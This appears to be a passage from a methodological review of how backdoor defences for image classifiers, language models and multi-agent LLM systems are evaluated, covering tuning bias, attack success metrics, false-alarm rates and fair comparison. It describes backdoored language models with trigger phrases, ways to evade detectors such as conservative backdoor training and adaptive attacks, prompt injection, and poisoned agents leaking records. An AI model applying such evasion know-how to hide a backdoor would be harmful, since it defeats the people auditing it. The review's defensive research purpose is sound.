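A researcher who can see the last two columns might pick the highest threshold that brings attack success below 5%. The threshold is then 0.6 for the first attack and 0.2 for the second, and the published attack success rate is 4% for both. A defender can see only the accuracy column. If the defender decides beforehand to give up at most four points of accuracy, the threshold is 0.4 for both models and attack success averages 14%. The method is the same, so the researcher's lower figure comes entirely from seeing the attack's results.

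Choosing when to stop a repair can have the same effect. If a backdoor weakens during the repair and then partly recovers, a researcher can report results from the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through). A defender wouldn't know which checkpoint that was.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that tuning in BackdoorBench, the public test suite, favours a defence called Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP). ANP disturbs a model's neurons to find the ones that a backdoor probably uses, then deletes those past a threshold. BackdoorBench sets the threshold by attack success on the test set, which Xu and colleagues call "an oracle". They replaced this method with a rule that doesn't use attack success, and measured how much accuracy ANP then took from a model with no working backdoor. The loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 percentage points in the BadNets set-up, and from 1.78 to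 6.79 in the set-up for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. Xu and colleagues had predicted that the losses under the two rules would be within a point of each other.

A defender with the oracle can stop pruning as soon as attack success is low enough, but one without it may prune too much, as in these tests, or too little. In separate experiments with their own code, Xu and colleagues let ANP prune until accuracy had fallen by the two points they allowed, and it removed only 3 of 14 backdoors.

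Knowledge of the attack can also leak into a defence by accident. In an early version of those experiments, the code used the same random sequence to choose the images to poison and the defender's clean images, so the defender fine-tuned the model on correctly labelled originals of the same images that the attacker had poisoned. After Xu and colleagues fixed the error, successful removals fell from 47 of 48 to 37 of 48 in the main tests, and from 18 of 32 to none for one form of fine-pruning. They found the error by reading the code. A results table would not have revealed it, because the defender would have seemed to have an ordinary small set of clean images.

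Tuning matters more for methods that are sensitive to their settings. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting in each BackdoorBench defence and found that most of the defences were sensitive to it. The pruning method in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) has a different best threshold for each attack. *IBD-PSC* (2024) recommends a value of about 60% for one of its settings after testing a range of values on three attacks. The setting made little difference for two of them, so the recommendation is based mostly on the third.

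*BaDExpert* (2023), which detects triggered inputs, is more helpful to a defender because it reports results for a single fixed threshold, while acknowledging that the best threshold may differ between models. On CIFAR-10, the fixed threshold kept every attack's success rate below 20% and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 5%.

### What 183 papers tested

The choice of test attacks and datasets can favour a defence as much as tuning can. Abad and colleagues examined the experiments in 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. Most used three datasets and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset, while only about 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

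Most of the attacks were old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended (which lays a faint second image over the first), both date from 2017. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest attack in the top five, to 2021, but its developers published it in 2019. The defences most often used for comparison also dated from 2021 or earlier. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

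Abad and colleagues also report, without giving a percentage, that researchers have largely overlooked clean-label attacks. SIG is a clean-label attack, so researchers have not ignored these attacks entirely. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and the share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

The review contradicts itself in several places. Its introduction says that researchers "almost never" test defences against adaptive attackers, which is hard to reconcile with the 58% figure. That figure is more reliable because it comes from the count of papers. The introduction also says that over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while the conclusion says that 73% were tested only on those two. The introduction's version fits better with the finding that most papers used three datasets. The abstract says the review's own experiments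 covered 16 defences, but the number given elsewhere is 15. The list of these defences names 16 but puts two in the same row, which may explain the difference.

### The same defences on harder data

Abad and colleagues ran these defences on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They used four kinds of network and five attacks, which were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and the clean-label attack Narcissus. They tested poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also ran the defences with no attack. Every defence used the default settings in its official code. Not counting two of the detectors, 2,798 runs succeeded, and these took more than 170 days of computing.

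All five are published attacks, and none was designed against a particular defence in the test, although the introduction describes some of them as adaptive. The results are therefore evidence of how the defences perform on unfamiliar datasets and attacks, rather than against attackers who respond to a defence.

On MNIST, the best defences did well. PDB, for example, kept clean accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10%. On ImageNet-1K, only Meta-Sift combined low attack success with usable accuracy (about 71%). The other defences either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. NAD, which trains a suspect model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, reduced accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Its attack success averaged 50% even when there was no attack, probably because some of the ruined models gave the attacker's label to every image.

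The next table shows results for CIFAR-100, averaged over networks and attacks. Without an attack or a defence, the four networks averaged 79.9% accuracy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| BaDExpert | 82.4% | 66.8% | 73.9% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
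| NAD | 68.3% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.4% | 23.1% |

A paper that tested Spectral Signatures only with 0.5% of the images poisoned would report less than half the attack success of one that tested it only with 20% poisoned. One likely reason is that the method removes too few images by default to counter an attack at the higher rate.

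The attacks also get stronger as the poisoning rate rises, and Abad and colleagues don't report how often they succeed at each rate without a defence. The results for BaDExpert are a rough substitute, because they found that this defence hardly reduced attack success. Compared with those results, Spectral Signatures reduced attack success somewhat at a 0.5% poisoning rate and almost not at all at 20%.

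The columns don't all cover the same attacks. Narcissus poisons images from only one class, which makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages for 5% and 20% leave it out. NAD did much better against most of the other attacks than against Narcissus. Attack success against NAD may therefore have fallen from 33.2% to 20.5% only because the hardest attack was left out.

Failed runs can also make a defence look better. BaDExpert's average accuracy of 82.4% is higher than the undefended average, although a defence that can only reject inputs shouldn't raise accuracy. The figure matches the undefended average over just three of the four networks, so the runs on the fourth probably failed and were left out.

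The no-attack column shows that several low attack success rates don't indicate a useful defence. AIBD stopped almost every attack at the two lowest poisoning rates, but its models were right only about 3% of the time. Meta-Sift did badly on CIFAR-100 and best of all on ImageNet-1K, so testing it on only one of them could make it look either weak or strong.

Abad and colleagues measure this variation with a Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one defence it is

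MADS = average over experiments of [ average over datasets of | ASR on that dataset − mean ASR over all datasets | ]

where ASR is the attack success rate and an experiment is one fixed combination of the other conditions. If a defence leaves attack success at 10%, 40% and 85% on the three datasets, the mean is 45%, the differences are 35, 5 and 40 points, and the score is 26.7.

A low score means only that the results are consistent. A defence that left attack success at 90% on every dataset would score 0. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the lowest scores, but on ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace reduced clean accuracy to about 14%, I-BAU reduced it to about 2%, and PDB failed completely. The score is useful only alongside clean accuracy and a list of failed runs.

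### Default settings or equal tuning?

Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, because many papers give no clear way to pick settings for an unknown attack. Using defaults also prevents researchers from quietly tuning their favourite method on the test attack. But Abad and colleagues admit that this choice "may (and probably did)" make several defences look worse than they are.

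BaDExpert's poor results on CIFAR-100 may be due to tuning. Its developers found one threshold that kept attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its default settings left attack success between 67% and 99%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A badly placed threshold could explain both CIFAR-100 results by causing the detector to flag hardly any inputs. If so, a small adjustment might have fixed the problem. If the method simply doesn't work on 100 classes, tuning wouldn't have helped. The published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

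Default settings can also favour a defence, because developers choose them during their own experiments, mostly on small datasets with old attacks. Comparing defences at their default settings on CIFAR-10 with BadNets therefore gives an advantage to those tuned on or designed around that combination.

The alternative is to tune every defence with equal effort. This is fairer to methods that need adjusting, but effort is hard to define. Twenty attempts per defence can cover one setting thoroughly but not five. The number of attempts also has to be equal because a defence that is tried more often has more chances of a good result by luck. Suppose a defence's true attack success rate is 20% whatever its settings, but results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five percentage points. One attempt gives about 20% on average, while the best of 20 gives about 11%. Such variation is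 common. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times, attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

Equal effort should also include checking that the rival methods work as intended. Xu and colleagues' own version of NAD at first removed none of 14 backdoors, because the fine-tuned copy it imitated still contained the backdoor. After they rebuilt that copy, NAD removed 13. Correcting errors in their version of Neural Cleanse raised its detections from 9 of 14 poisoned models to all 14. Researchers have less reason to look for such errors when a rival's method does badly than when their own does. Using official code with default settings makes these errors less likely.

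Equal tuning also needs a rule about which data the tuning may use. The strictest rule allows only clean data. For instance, a defender could prune as much as possible without losing more than two points of clean accuracy. This method requires no knowledge of the attack, but it may prune too little or too much.

A second rule lets defenders tune on an attack they stage themselves. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), which introduced ANP, suggests tuning against a known attack, such as BadNets, and keeping the same value for an unknown one. A value of 0.2 for one of ANP's main settings, chosen this way, also worked against Blended. Changing that setting had much the same effect on ANP for all three attacks in the test. The rule is less reliable for a method whose best setting differs from attack to attack.

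*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) took defence settings that earlier researchers had optimised against a BadNets patch, applied them to a different attack, and reduced the amount of pruning to keep the accuracy loss within 2%. Tuning the fine-tuning and fine-pruning defences further brought no significant improvement. This check is reassuring because the paper proposes an attack, and weak defences would have made its results look better. The paper also found that fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more when the defender accepted a larger loss of accuracy, so the limit on accuracy loss should be the same for every method.

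In ordinary machine learning, the standard safeguard is to choose settings on one set of data and measure performance on another, a procedure *Mithridates* (2023) describes for training models. For backdoor defences, separating the images isn't enough. If a researcher tunes on half of the triggered images and tests on the other half, both halves contain the same trigger, so the settings can still fit that attack. The test has to use attacks that weren't used in tuning.

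When researchers can keep some attacks out of the tuning process, tuning every defence equally gives a better estimate of what a competent defender could achieve. Default settings are the better choice if nobody can enforce that separation, because their faults are at least visible in public code. Publishing results for both default and tuned settings would show how much each defence depends on tuning.

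### Narrow test attacks

Choosing settings in advance doesn't help if the test attack happens to suit the defence. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) criticised defences for assuming too much about the trigger and for being tested on too few training set-ups and without adaptive attackers. Garg had helped to create both the BadNets attack and fine-pruning, one of the defences they criticised.

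Fine-pruning relies on triggered and clean inputs activating different neurons. They did so in an earlier face-recognition model with sunglasses as the trigger. When Veldanda and Garg trained a model with the same trigger but different training settings, clean inputs also activated the backdoor's neurons and fine-pruning failed.

The STRIP defence overlays each incoming image with other images and treats it as triggered if the model keeps giving the same label. This assumes that the trigger always leads to one label and overrides everything else. In the next-digit attack from *BadNets*, the output depends on the digit as well as the trigger, and STRIP missed 99.22% of triggered images.

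Veldanda and Garg tested the defences on nine kinds of backdoored model and counted a defence as successful if it left the attack with a success rate below 20%. Fine-pruning succeeded on one kind and STRIP on two. Neural Cleanse succeeded on three, though for two of these they had to tell it which label the attacker wanted. The paper is short and covers only a few early defences, but its basic criticism has held up.

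Xu and colleagues' results from 2026 show the same problem in BackdoorBench. They counted a backdoor as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 tests, but removed the backdoors planted by four other attacks, including Blended, in only 1 of 69. A study that tested only BadNets would have found no failures for these methods.

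The training schedule of the poisoned model also affected the results. BackdoorBench normally reduces the size of the training steps as training goes on. When Xu and colleagues turned this reduction off, the three methods removed the BadNets backdoor in only 15 of 33 tests, although the trigger and the defences hadn't changed.

### How intensely the backdoor was trained

Yan and colleagues tested how well backdoor detectors for language models work when training intensity varies. They planted backdoors in text classifiers at three intensities. Moderate training used typical settings, conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller updates, and aggressive training ran much longer with larger updates. The classifiers labelled film reviews by sentiment (SST-2) or detected hate speech (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

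Two of the detectors, DBS and PICCOLO, search for a trigger. The third, a meta classifier, learns from clean and backdoored models to recognise backdoors from statistics of a model's weights. On a standard benchmark from TrojAI, the US research programme, DBS and the meta classifier each caught 69% of backdoored models and PICCOLO caught 81%. The next table shows the share each detector caught in Yan and colleagues' main experiment, averaged over the three triggers.

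| Task and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech, meta classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Sentiment, DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Sentiment, PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Sentiment, meta classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

The meta classifier's fall from 100% to 0% is the most striking result. It had learned from models trained with the benchmark's usual settings, and the weights of aggressively trained models were quite different. The classifier therefore relied on an assumption about how attackers train, as well as on labelled examples. Yan and colleagues suggest training such detectors on models trained at a range of intensities.

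The backdoors that escaped detection still worked. Conservative training gave average attack success rates of 74% to 91%, compared with 75% to 98% for moderate training, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Researchers who build a benchmark usually want backdoors that work as well as possible, but an attacker may well accept a slightly weaker backdoor that is harder to find.

Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector, but not in the other six. For instance, PICCOLO detected a larger share of aggressively trained sentiment models than of moderately trained ones. The percentages cover only backdoored models, so a detector that flagged every model would score 100%. On the TrojAI benchmark, DBS wrongly flagged 17% of clean models, so some of its correct detections may have been by chance.

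The main results are for one language model, RoBERTa-Base. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with three others, including a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. But all four were classifiers, so the figures may not apply to models that write text or use tools.

### Attackers who know the defence

Yan and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to know which detector the defender uses, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Assuming this knowledge is realistic because researchers publish their defences, often with code, and the defender has to choose a method first, so the attacker can study it before acting. Testing a defence against attacks from 2017 doesn't show how well it withstands an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

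Adaptive tests matter most for defences with a clear assumption, since an informed attacker will try to break that assumption. Veldanda and Garg observed in 2020 that other researchers had broken most backdoor defences soon after publication. More recent evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), every type of defence let through more adaptive attacks than fixed ones.

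*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* sets a good example by testing its detector against increasingly capable attackers and describing the two that defeated it in as much detail as the others. The attacker lost nothing by making the first and simplest change, since the backdoor worked every time and clean accuracy didn't fall.

There are reasonable objections to relying on adaptive tests. Many real attackers will reuse a known method, and a defence that stops them is useful even if an expert could get past it. Adaptive attacks are also hard to design, as Xiao and colleagues found with LATTE, so one may fail only because the researchers didn't try hard enough. An adaptive attack's failure can count as evidence for a defence only if the attack succeeds against an undefended system.

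Among the 58% of papers that considered an adaptive attacker, the effort put into the attack may range from a brief attempt to months of work. Results also depend on whether the attacker knows only the defence's general method or also its threshold and clean data.

Developers usually run these tests on their own defences and have little incentive to find an attack that works. Shared results tables weaken that incentive further, because a developer who tries five adaptive attacks and reports that two broke the defence can look worse than one who tries none. A table can avoid this by showing results for a common set of attacks and for adaptive attacks in separate columns, and by marking where a defence is untested.

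## What must be measured besides the attack success rate?

The attack success rate alone can mislead, even when the test attacks are well chosen. It falls when a defence removes a backdoor, but it also falls when the defence ruins the model or when the model gives the same harmful answer in different words. It can also be low because the attack never worked.

### When a lower rate isn't a repair

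Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, fine-tuned two open language models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse any request that began "Current year: 2024". They then looked for the attention heads behind this behaviour. An attention head is a small part of the network that carries information from one position in the text to another. They averaged each head's output over triggered requests, put that average into the model while it read a clean request, and measured how much more likely the model was to refuse.

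They tried two repairs. The first switched off the highest-ranked heads. With 32 heads off, about 3% of the total, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 69.5% in Llama and to 90.6% in Qwen. The second subtracted the sum of those 32 heads' average outputs from the model's internal state at one layer. At the best layer, the rate fell to 4.7% in Llama and 25% in Qwen.

However, an answer counted as a successful attack only if it contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that refused in different words or produced nonsense therefore counted as repaired. Yu and colleagues don't report how useful either model was after the repair. The abstract of a later version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, also gives only attack success rates.

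A researcher who repeated both repairs got similar rates, then had another language model sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 of Llama's heads off, the attack success rate on new requests was 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of them. In 58 of 256 answers, it had only switched to some version of "We are sorry". Switching off just two of Qwen's heads harmed its answers to ordinary requests, but the attack success rate didn't fall noticeably until four were off.

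For the second repair, the researcher compared the share of good answers with the share expected if the trigger had no effect:

usefulness restored = good answers to triggered requests ÷ good answers expected without the trigger

This was 30.5 ÷ 65.6, or 46%, for Llama and 20.7 ÷ 73.8, or 28%, for Qwen. The estimates based on attack success rate were 95% and 75%. The attack success rate was also misleading about which layer to use in Llama. Subtracting at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as subtracting at layer 20. The sorting model's labels matched the researcher's on 256 of 280 answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the repeated refusals are easy to recognise.

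A scoring rule can also count too many attacks as successful. Yu and colleagues tested a second backdoor that made the models comply with harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful unless the answer contained a refusal phrase. Nonsense counts as a successful attack under this rule but as a repair under the exact-sentence rule. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for removing this backdoor, so the test also needs to include harmless requests.

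One way to penalise a ruined model is to combine attack success and accuracy in a single score. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, do this with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

For language models, accuracy is the score on MMLU exam questions. On the programme's leaderboard, the entry with the lowest attack success rate (40.5%) had a fidelity of 0.30 and scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing gives on four-choice questions. The top entry had an attack success rate of 66.3% but scored 57.8% on MMLU, for a fidelity of 0.52.

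Fidelity still scores a ruined model too highly. If the original model scored 59% on MMLU, a model that only guesses would score about 25%, or 42% of the original accuracy. A repair that reduced the model to guessing but stopped every attack would therefore have a fidelity of 0.42, higher than the 0.40 for a repair that stopped 40% of attacks without any damage. Retained accuracy and the share of attacks stopped are more informative when researchers report them separately.

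A low attack success rate also means little unless the attack works without the defence. A rate of 10% is impressive if the undefended rate is 95%, but not if it is 12%. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports how often its backdoored models respond to the trigger as intended, and scores the detectors only on inputs where the trigger worked, so that triggers with no effect don't count as missed attacks.

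The test items may not be attacks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics from a large jailbreak study. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be acceptable for two.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a fuller set of measures for a backdoor that needs both a trigger and a particular kind of prompt. The attack worked on 80.9% of prompts with both, while the model was right on about 94% of the control prompts, which had only one of the two. Removing the 10% of training examples that one method ranked as most responsible for the attack cut its success rate to about 5%, with little change in clean accuracy. The paper also checked whether each method wrongly selected harmless examples containing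 the trigger, and one method selected them about twice as often as random selection did.

### How many alarms are right?

Defenders usually don't know whether a model is poisoned, so they will often run a defence on clean models. A no-attack condition shows how the defence affects those models, and Abad and colleagues recorded whether each of the 183 papers they reviewed included one. The main result in this condition is the loss of accuracy on a clean model for a repair, and the false positive rate for a detector.

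Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. If b is the share of models that are poisoned, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a detector has d = 95% and f = 5%. In a test with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean models, it raises 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. If only 100 of the 10,000 models are poisoned, the same detector raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are right.

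The same calculation applies to inputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a detector that caught 1,386 of 1,500 manipulated inputs (92.4%) in an image-search task and flagged 9.93% of clean ones.

| Share poisoned or manipulated | Alarms right, 95%/5% detector | Alarms right, image-search detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
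| 10% | 68% | 51% |
| 1% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1% |

An alarm can still be useful when most alarms are false. In the 1% case, the first detector narrows 10,000 models to 590 and misses only five of the 100 poisoned ones. If a second detector were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, 78% of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. But the errors may well be related, because both detectors could flag the same unplanted trigger, like the tennis ball. Reese and colleagues call such triggers "natural" trojans.

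If 1% of models are poisoned, the first detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% for 95% of its alarms to be right. To show this with reasonable confidence, a researcher would have to test about 6,000 clean models without a single false alarm. The test of Microsoft's scanner used 13 clean models, too few to rule out a false positive rate at which only about 4% of its alarms would be right.

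Reese and colleagues measure detection mainly by AUC. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on how common poisoned models are, so a defender can't work out from it how many alarms to expect or how many will be right.

### Four outcomes in a system of agents

In a system of agents, a defence can succeed in one respect and fail in another. It may or may not:

- detect the poisoned agents
- protect the honest agents from isolation and persuasion
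- preserve the right final answer
- act before the attack does other harm

These invented runs of the eight-agent example show how the four can come apart. The correct answer is A.

| Run | Poisoned agents isolated | Honest agents isolated | Honest agents persuaded | Final answer | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3, at the start | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A | None |
| 2 | 3 of 3, just before the vote | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | B | None |
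| 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A | A poisoned agent emails out a customer's record |
| 4 | 1 of 3, at the start | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | A | The isolated honest agents' work is lost |

A researcher who recorded only detection would rate runs 1 and 2 the same, and one who recorded only the final answer would rate runs 1, 3 and 4 the same. Measures also disagree in real tests. When Xiao and colleagues tested agents that choose tools, BlindGuard was worse than chance at identifying the poisoned ones but best at preventing use of the attacker's tool.

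A researcher can measure early harm by counting how many poisoned messages honest agents read before the defence acts. In the example, five honest agents each read three poisoned messages per round, so a defence that isolates the right agents after one round allows 15 readings, and one that waits for two rounds allows 30. Actions such as sending an email or making a payment need a separate count, because later isolation can't undo them.

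Isolation may not end the harm either. Yang and colleagues distinguish containing an attack from recovering from it. If an agent has written a false claim into shared memory or passed a password to another agent, removing the first agent leaves the claim in memory or the password with the other agent. To test recovery, a researcher can remove the poisoned agents, give the system a new task, and check whether it still acts on what they left behind.

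The attack success rate can have different units. Suppose the attacker persuades all five honest agents in 20 of 100 runs and none in the other 80. The rate is 20% whether the researcher counts honest agents or runs that end in a majority for B. If the attacker instead persuades one honest agent in every run, the rate per agent is still 20%, but every vote is tied at four each and the rate per run is 0%. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluation works and found that 13 calculated an attack success rate, with varying units and definitions of success. They recommend naming the unit, for example "per-run" or "per-message" attack success rate.

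### Does the failure depend on interaction?

A malicious web page that misleads a group of agents might mislead a single agent just as often. To find out whether the attack depends on the agents' interaction, the researcher has to remove the interaction and see whether the failure remains.

In the eight-agent example, the simplest comparison is with a run in which every agent answers and votes without reading any messages. Suppose B wins 20% of these votes because the honest agents sometimes make mistakes or split their votes. If B wins 50% when the agents exchange messages, the discussion adds 30 percentage points. If B instead wins 50% both with and without messages, the discussion makes no overall difference, and the result comes from the agents' separate votes. If B wins less often with messages, the discussion protects the system.

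Cutting every message also removes the honest agents' chance to correct one another. A closer comparison keeps the discussion but replaces the poisoned agents' messages with ordinary ones of similar length and leaves their votes for B unchanged. Any difference from the full attack then comes from the content of the poisoned agents' messages.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If a single agent could fail in the same way, the researcher should test one agent with the same model, tools and malicious content. Some failures, such as secret coordination of votes, require more than one agent. To test for these, the researcher has to keep the group and change the relationship between its members. MESA, a method for finding the links that matter most for security, does this by removing or masking links between agents.

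Xiao and colleagues' attack passes this kind of test because it stays dormant without enough poisoned peers. Such evidence is uncommon. Yang and colleagues found 21 works on failures that a single agent might also suffer, but only six of them compared the group with one agent. Of 36 works on effects that have no meaningful single-agent version, 12 varied the relationship in question. The remaining works may well describe real attacks, but they don't show that interaction causes or worsens them.

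### How much could the result vary?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 2 of 20 test questions, or 10%. The usual quick formula for a 95% confidence interval gives −3% to 23%, which can't be right because a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With p as the measured rate and n as the number of questions, it is

centre = (p + 1.96² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ n)

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + 1.96² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + 1.96² ÷ n)

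For 2 of 20, the centre is 0.164 and the half-width 0.137, so the interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%.

| Measured attack success | 95% interval, 20 questions | 95% interval, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 4% |
| 10% | 3% to 30% | 6% to 17% |
| 30% | 15% to 52% | 22% to 40% |

If one defence leaves attack success at 10% and another at 30%, each on its own set of 20 questions, the true difference could lie between about −5 and 43 points. With 100 questions each, the range is about 9 to 31 points, which is good evidence that the first defence did better.

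Running the same 20 questions five times isn't as good as using 100 questions, because some questions are easier to attack than others. If r is the number of runs and c the correlation between results on the same question, the sample is worth about

questions × r ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × c)

If runs of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, five runs of 20 questions give about as much information as one run of 33 questions. Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much the model's randomness affects the results. Training also adds variation. Testing one poisoned model on a thousand images gives a narrow confidence interval for that model, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work on a model trained with the same attack and a different random seed.

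Researchers also have to keep repeated runs separate from repeated attempts by the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 attempts at each request and succeeded if its best attempt worked, while its rival had only one scored attempt. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

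1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each request from the large jailbreak study 50 times without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The original study had reported 31% for one attempt, though with a different judge. An evaluation should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the success rate within a stated number of attempts.

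A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation, not for errors in the measure itself. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on both estimates the rate at 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. Using more questions would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting either estimate.

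### Time, memory and paid calls

A defence uses resources every time it runs, whether or not there is an attack. If a judge checks all 24 messages in each run of the eight-agent system and one run in 100 is under attack, the judge makes 2,400 checks per attack. If the defence stops 80% of attacks, that is 3,000 checks for each attack stopped. False alarms use further resources, such as the time someone spends investigating them.

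Reese and colleagues are unusual in listing run times beside their results. The entries on the language-model leaderboard took between about 4.5 and 19 hours, and the slowest also had the lowest fidelity, at 0.22. Run times varied even more for a detector that examines weights, from about ten minutes on one set of malware classifiers (AUC 0.99) to 34 hours on models that locate objects in pictures (AUC 0.75). Reese and colleagues explain that the slow version extracted many more features from the weights.

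A defender may not have enough memory to use a method. A seven-billion-parameter reference model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, in addition to the memory used by the model it protects. Voting methods that train 250 small classifiers have to store and run them all. For paid services, the number of calls and the amount of text are better measures than the bill, because prices change.

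### What the 2026 surveys found missing

Yang and colleagues' audit shows that agent-security tests often record a run in detail without establishing what caused the result. Twenty of the 44 works kept a full trace of each run, but only one of these explicitly recorded which events depended on which. A trace may show that one agent read a false claim and another later used a tool, but not whether the claim led to the tool use. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the run without the claim to see whether the agent still uses the tool.

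The tests also cover few kinds of system. The set of agents was fixed in 42 works, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents, all under one administrator. The tests therefore offer little evidence about systems where unknown agents join or where the defender has to withdraw an agent's access partway through. Recovery received less direct testing than prevention and containment.

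Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent system under threat and by how quickly the harm appears. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested harm that builds up across sessions. A test that ends with the first answer would miss a false memory that an agent stores today and acts on weeks later. Chu also claims that none of the benchmarks tested slow or hidden threats, such as backdoors in a model's weights. This is harder to accept, because the survey lists BackdoorLLM under slow or hidden threats and describes it as a comprehensive benchmark of backdoor attacks.

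Chu's survey found no published defence for seven of its 28 combinations of system part and timescale, and three of those seven already had documented attacks. Chu alone classified the papers and warns that individual counts could be off by one, so a combination listed as having no defence may have one.

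## What does a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison tests every defence against the same attacks, on the same data and with the same measures. It also requires researchers to decide what information each defence may use. Published protocols tend to be weaker on this point, because they usually list the kinds of information a method uses but seldom specify how much of it the method received or what happens when it is missing or wrong.

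### What existing protocols hold equal

Shared platforms deal with the simplest problem, that researchers test their methods under different conditions. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two well-known attacks whose results were hard to compare because their developers had used different triggers, datasets and networks. The TrojanZoo platform puts 12 attacks and 15 defences into one program with common datasets, networks and measures. It also lists the idea behind each defence, such as fine-pruning's assumption about rarely active neurons. The list is a helpful record of what each defence assumes about the attack, but it has no column for what the defender must supply, such as clean data.

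In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) group attacks on text classifiers by what the attacker releases. An attacker who releases a poisoned dataset can change only the examples and doesn't know which model the victim will train. An attacker who releases a poisoned general-purpose model controls its training but doesn't know what task it will be used for. An attacker who releases a model already fine-tuned for one task may have controlled the data, the model and the training. What the attacker releases also determines which defences can be compared. A method that filters training data helps only against a poisoned dataset, while a method that screens inputs can work in all three cases. Cui and colleagues report that three of the five defences in their toolkit, OpenBackdoor, need clean data to set a threshold, but they don't say how much clean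 data each one received.

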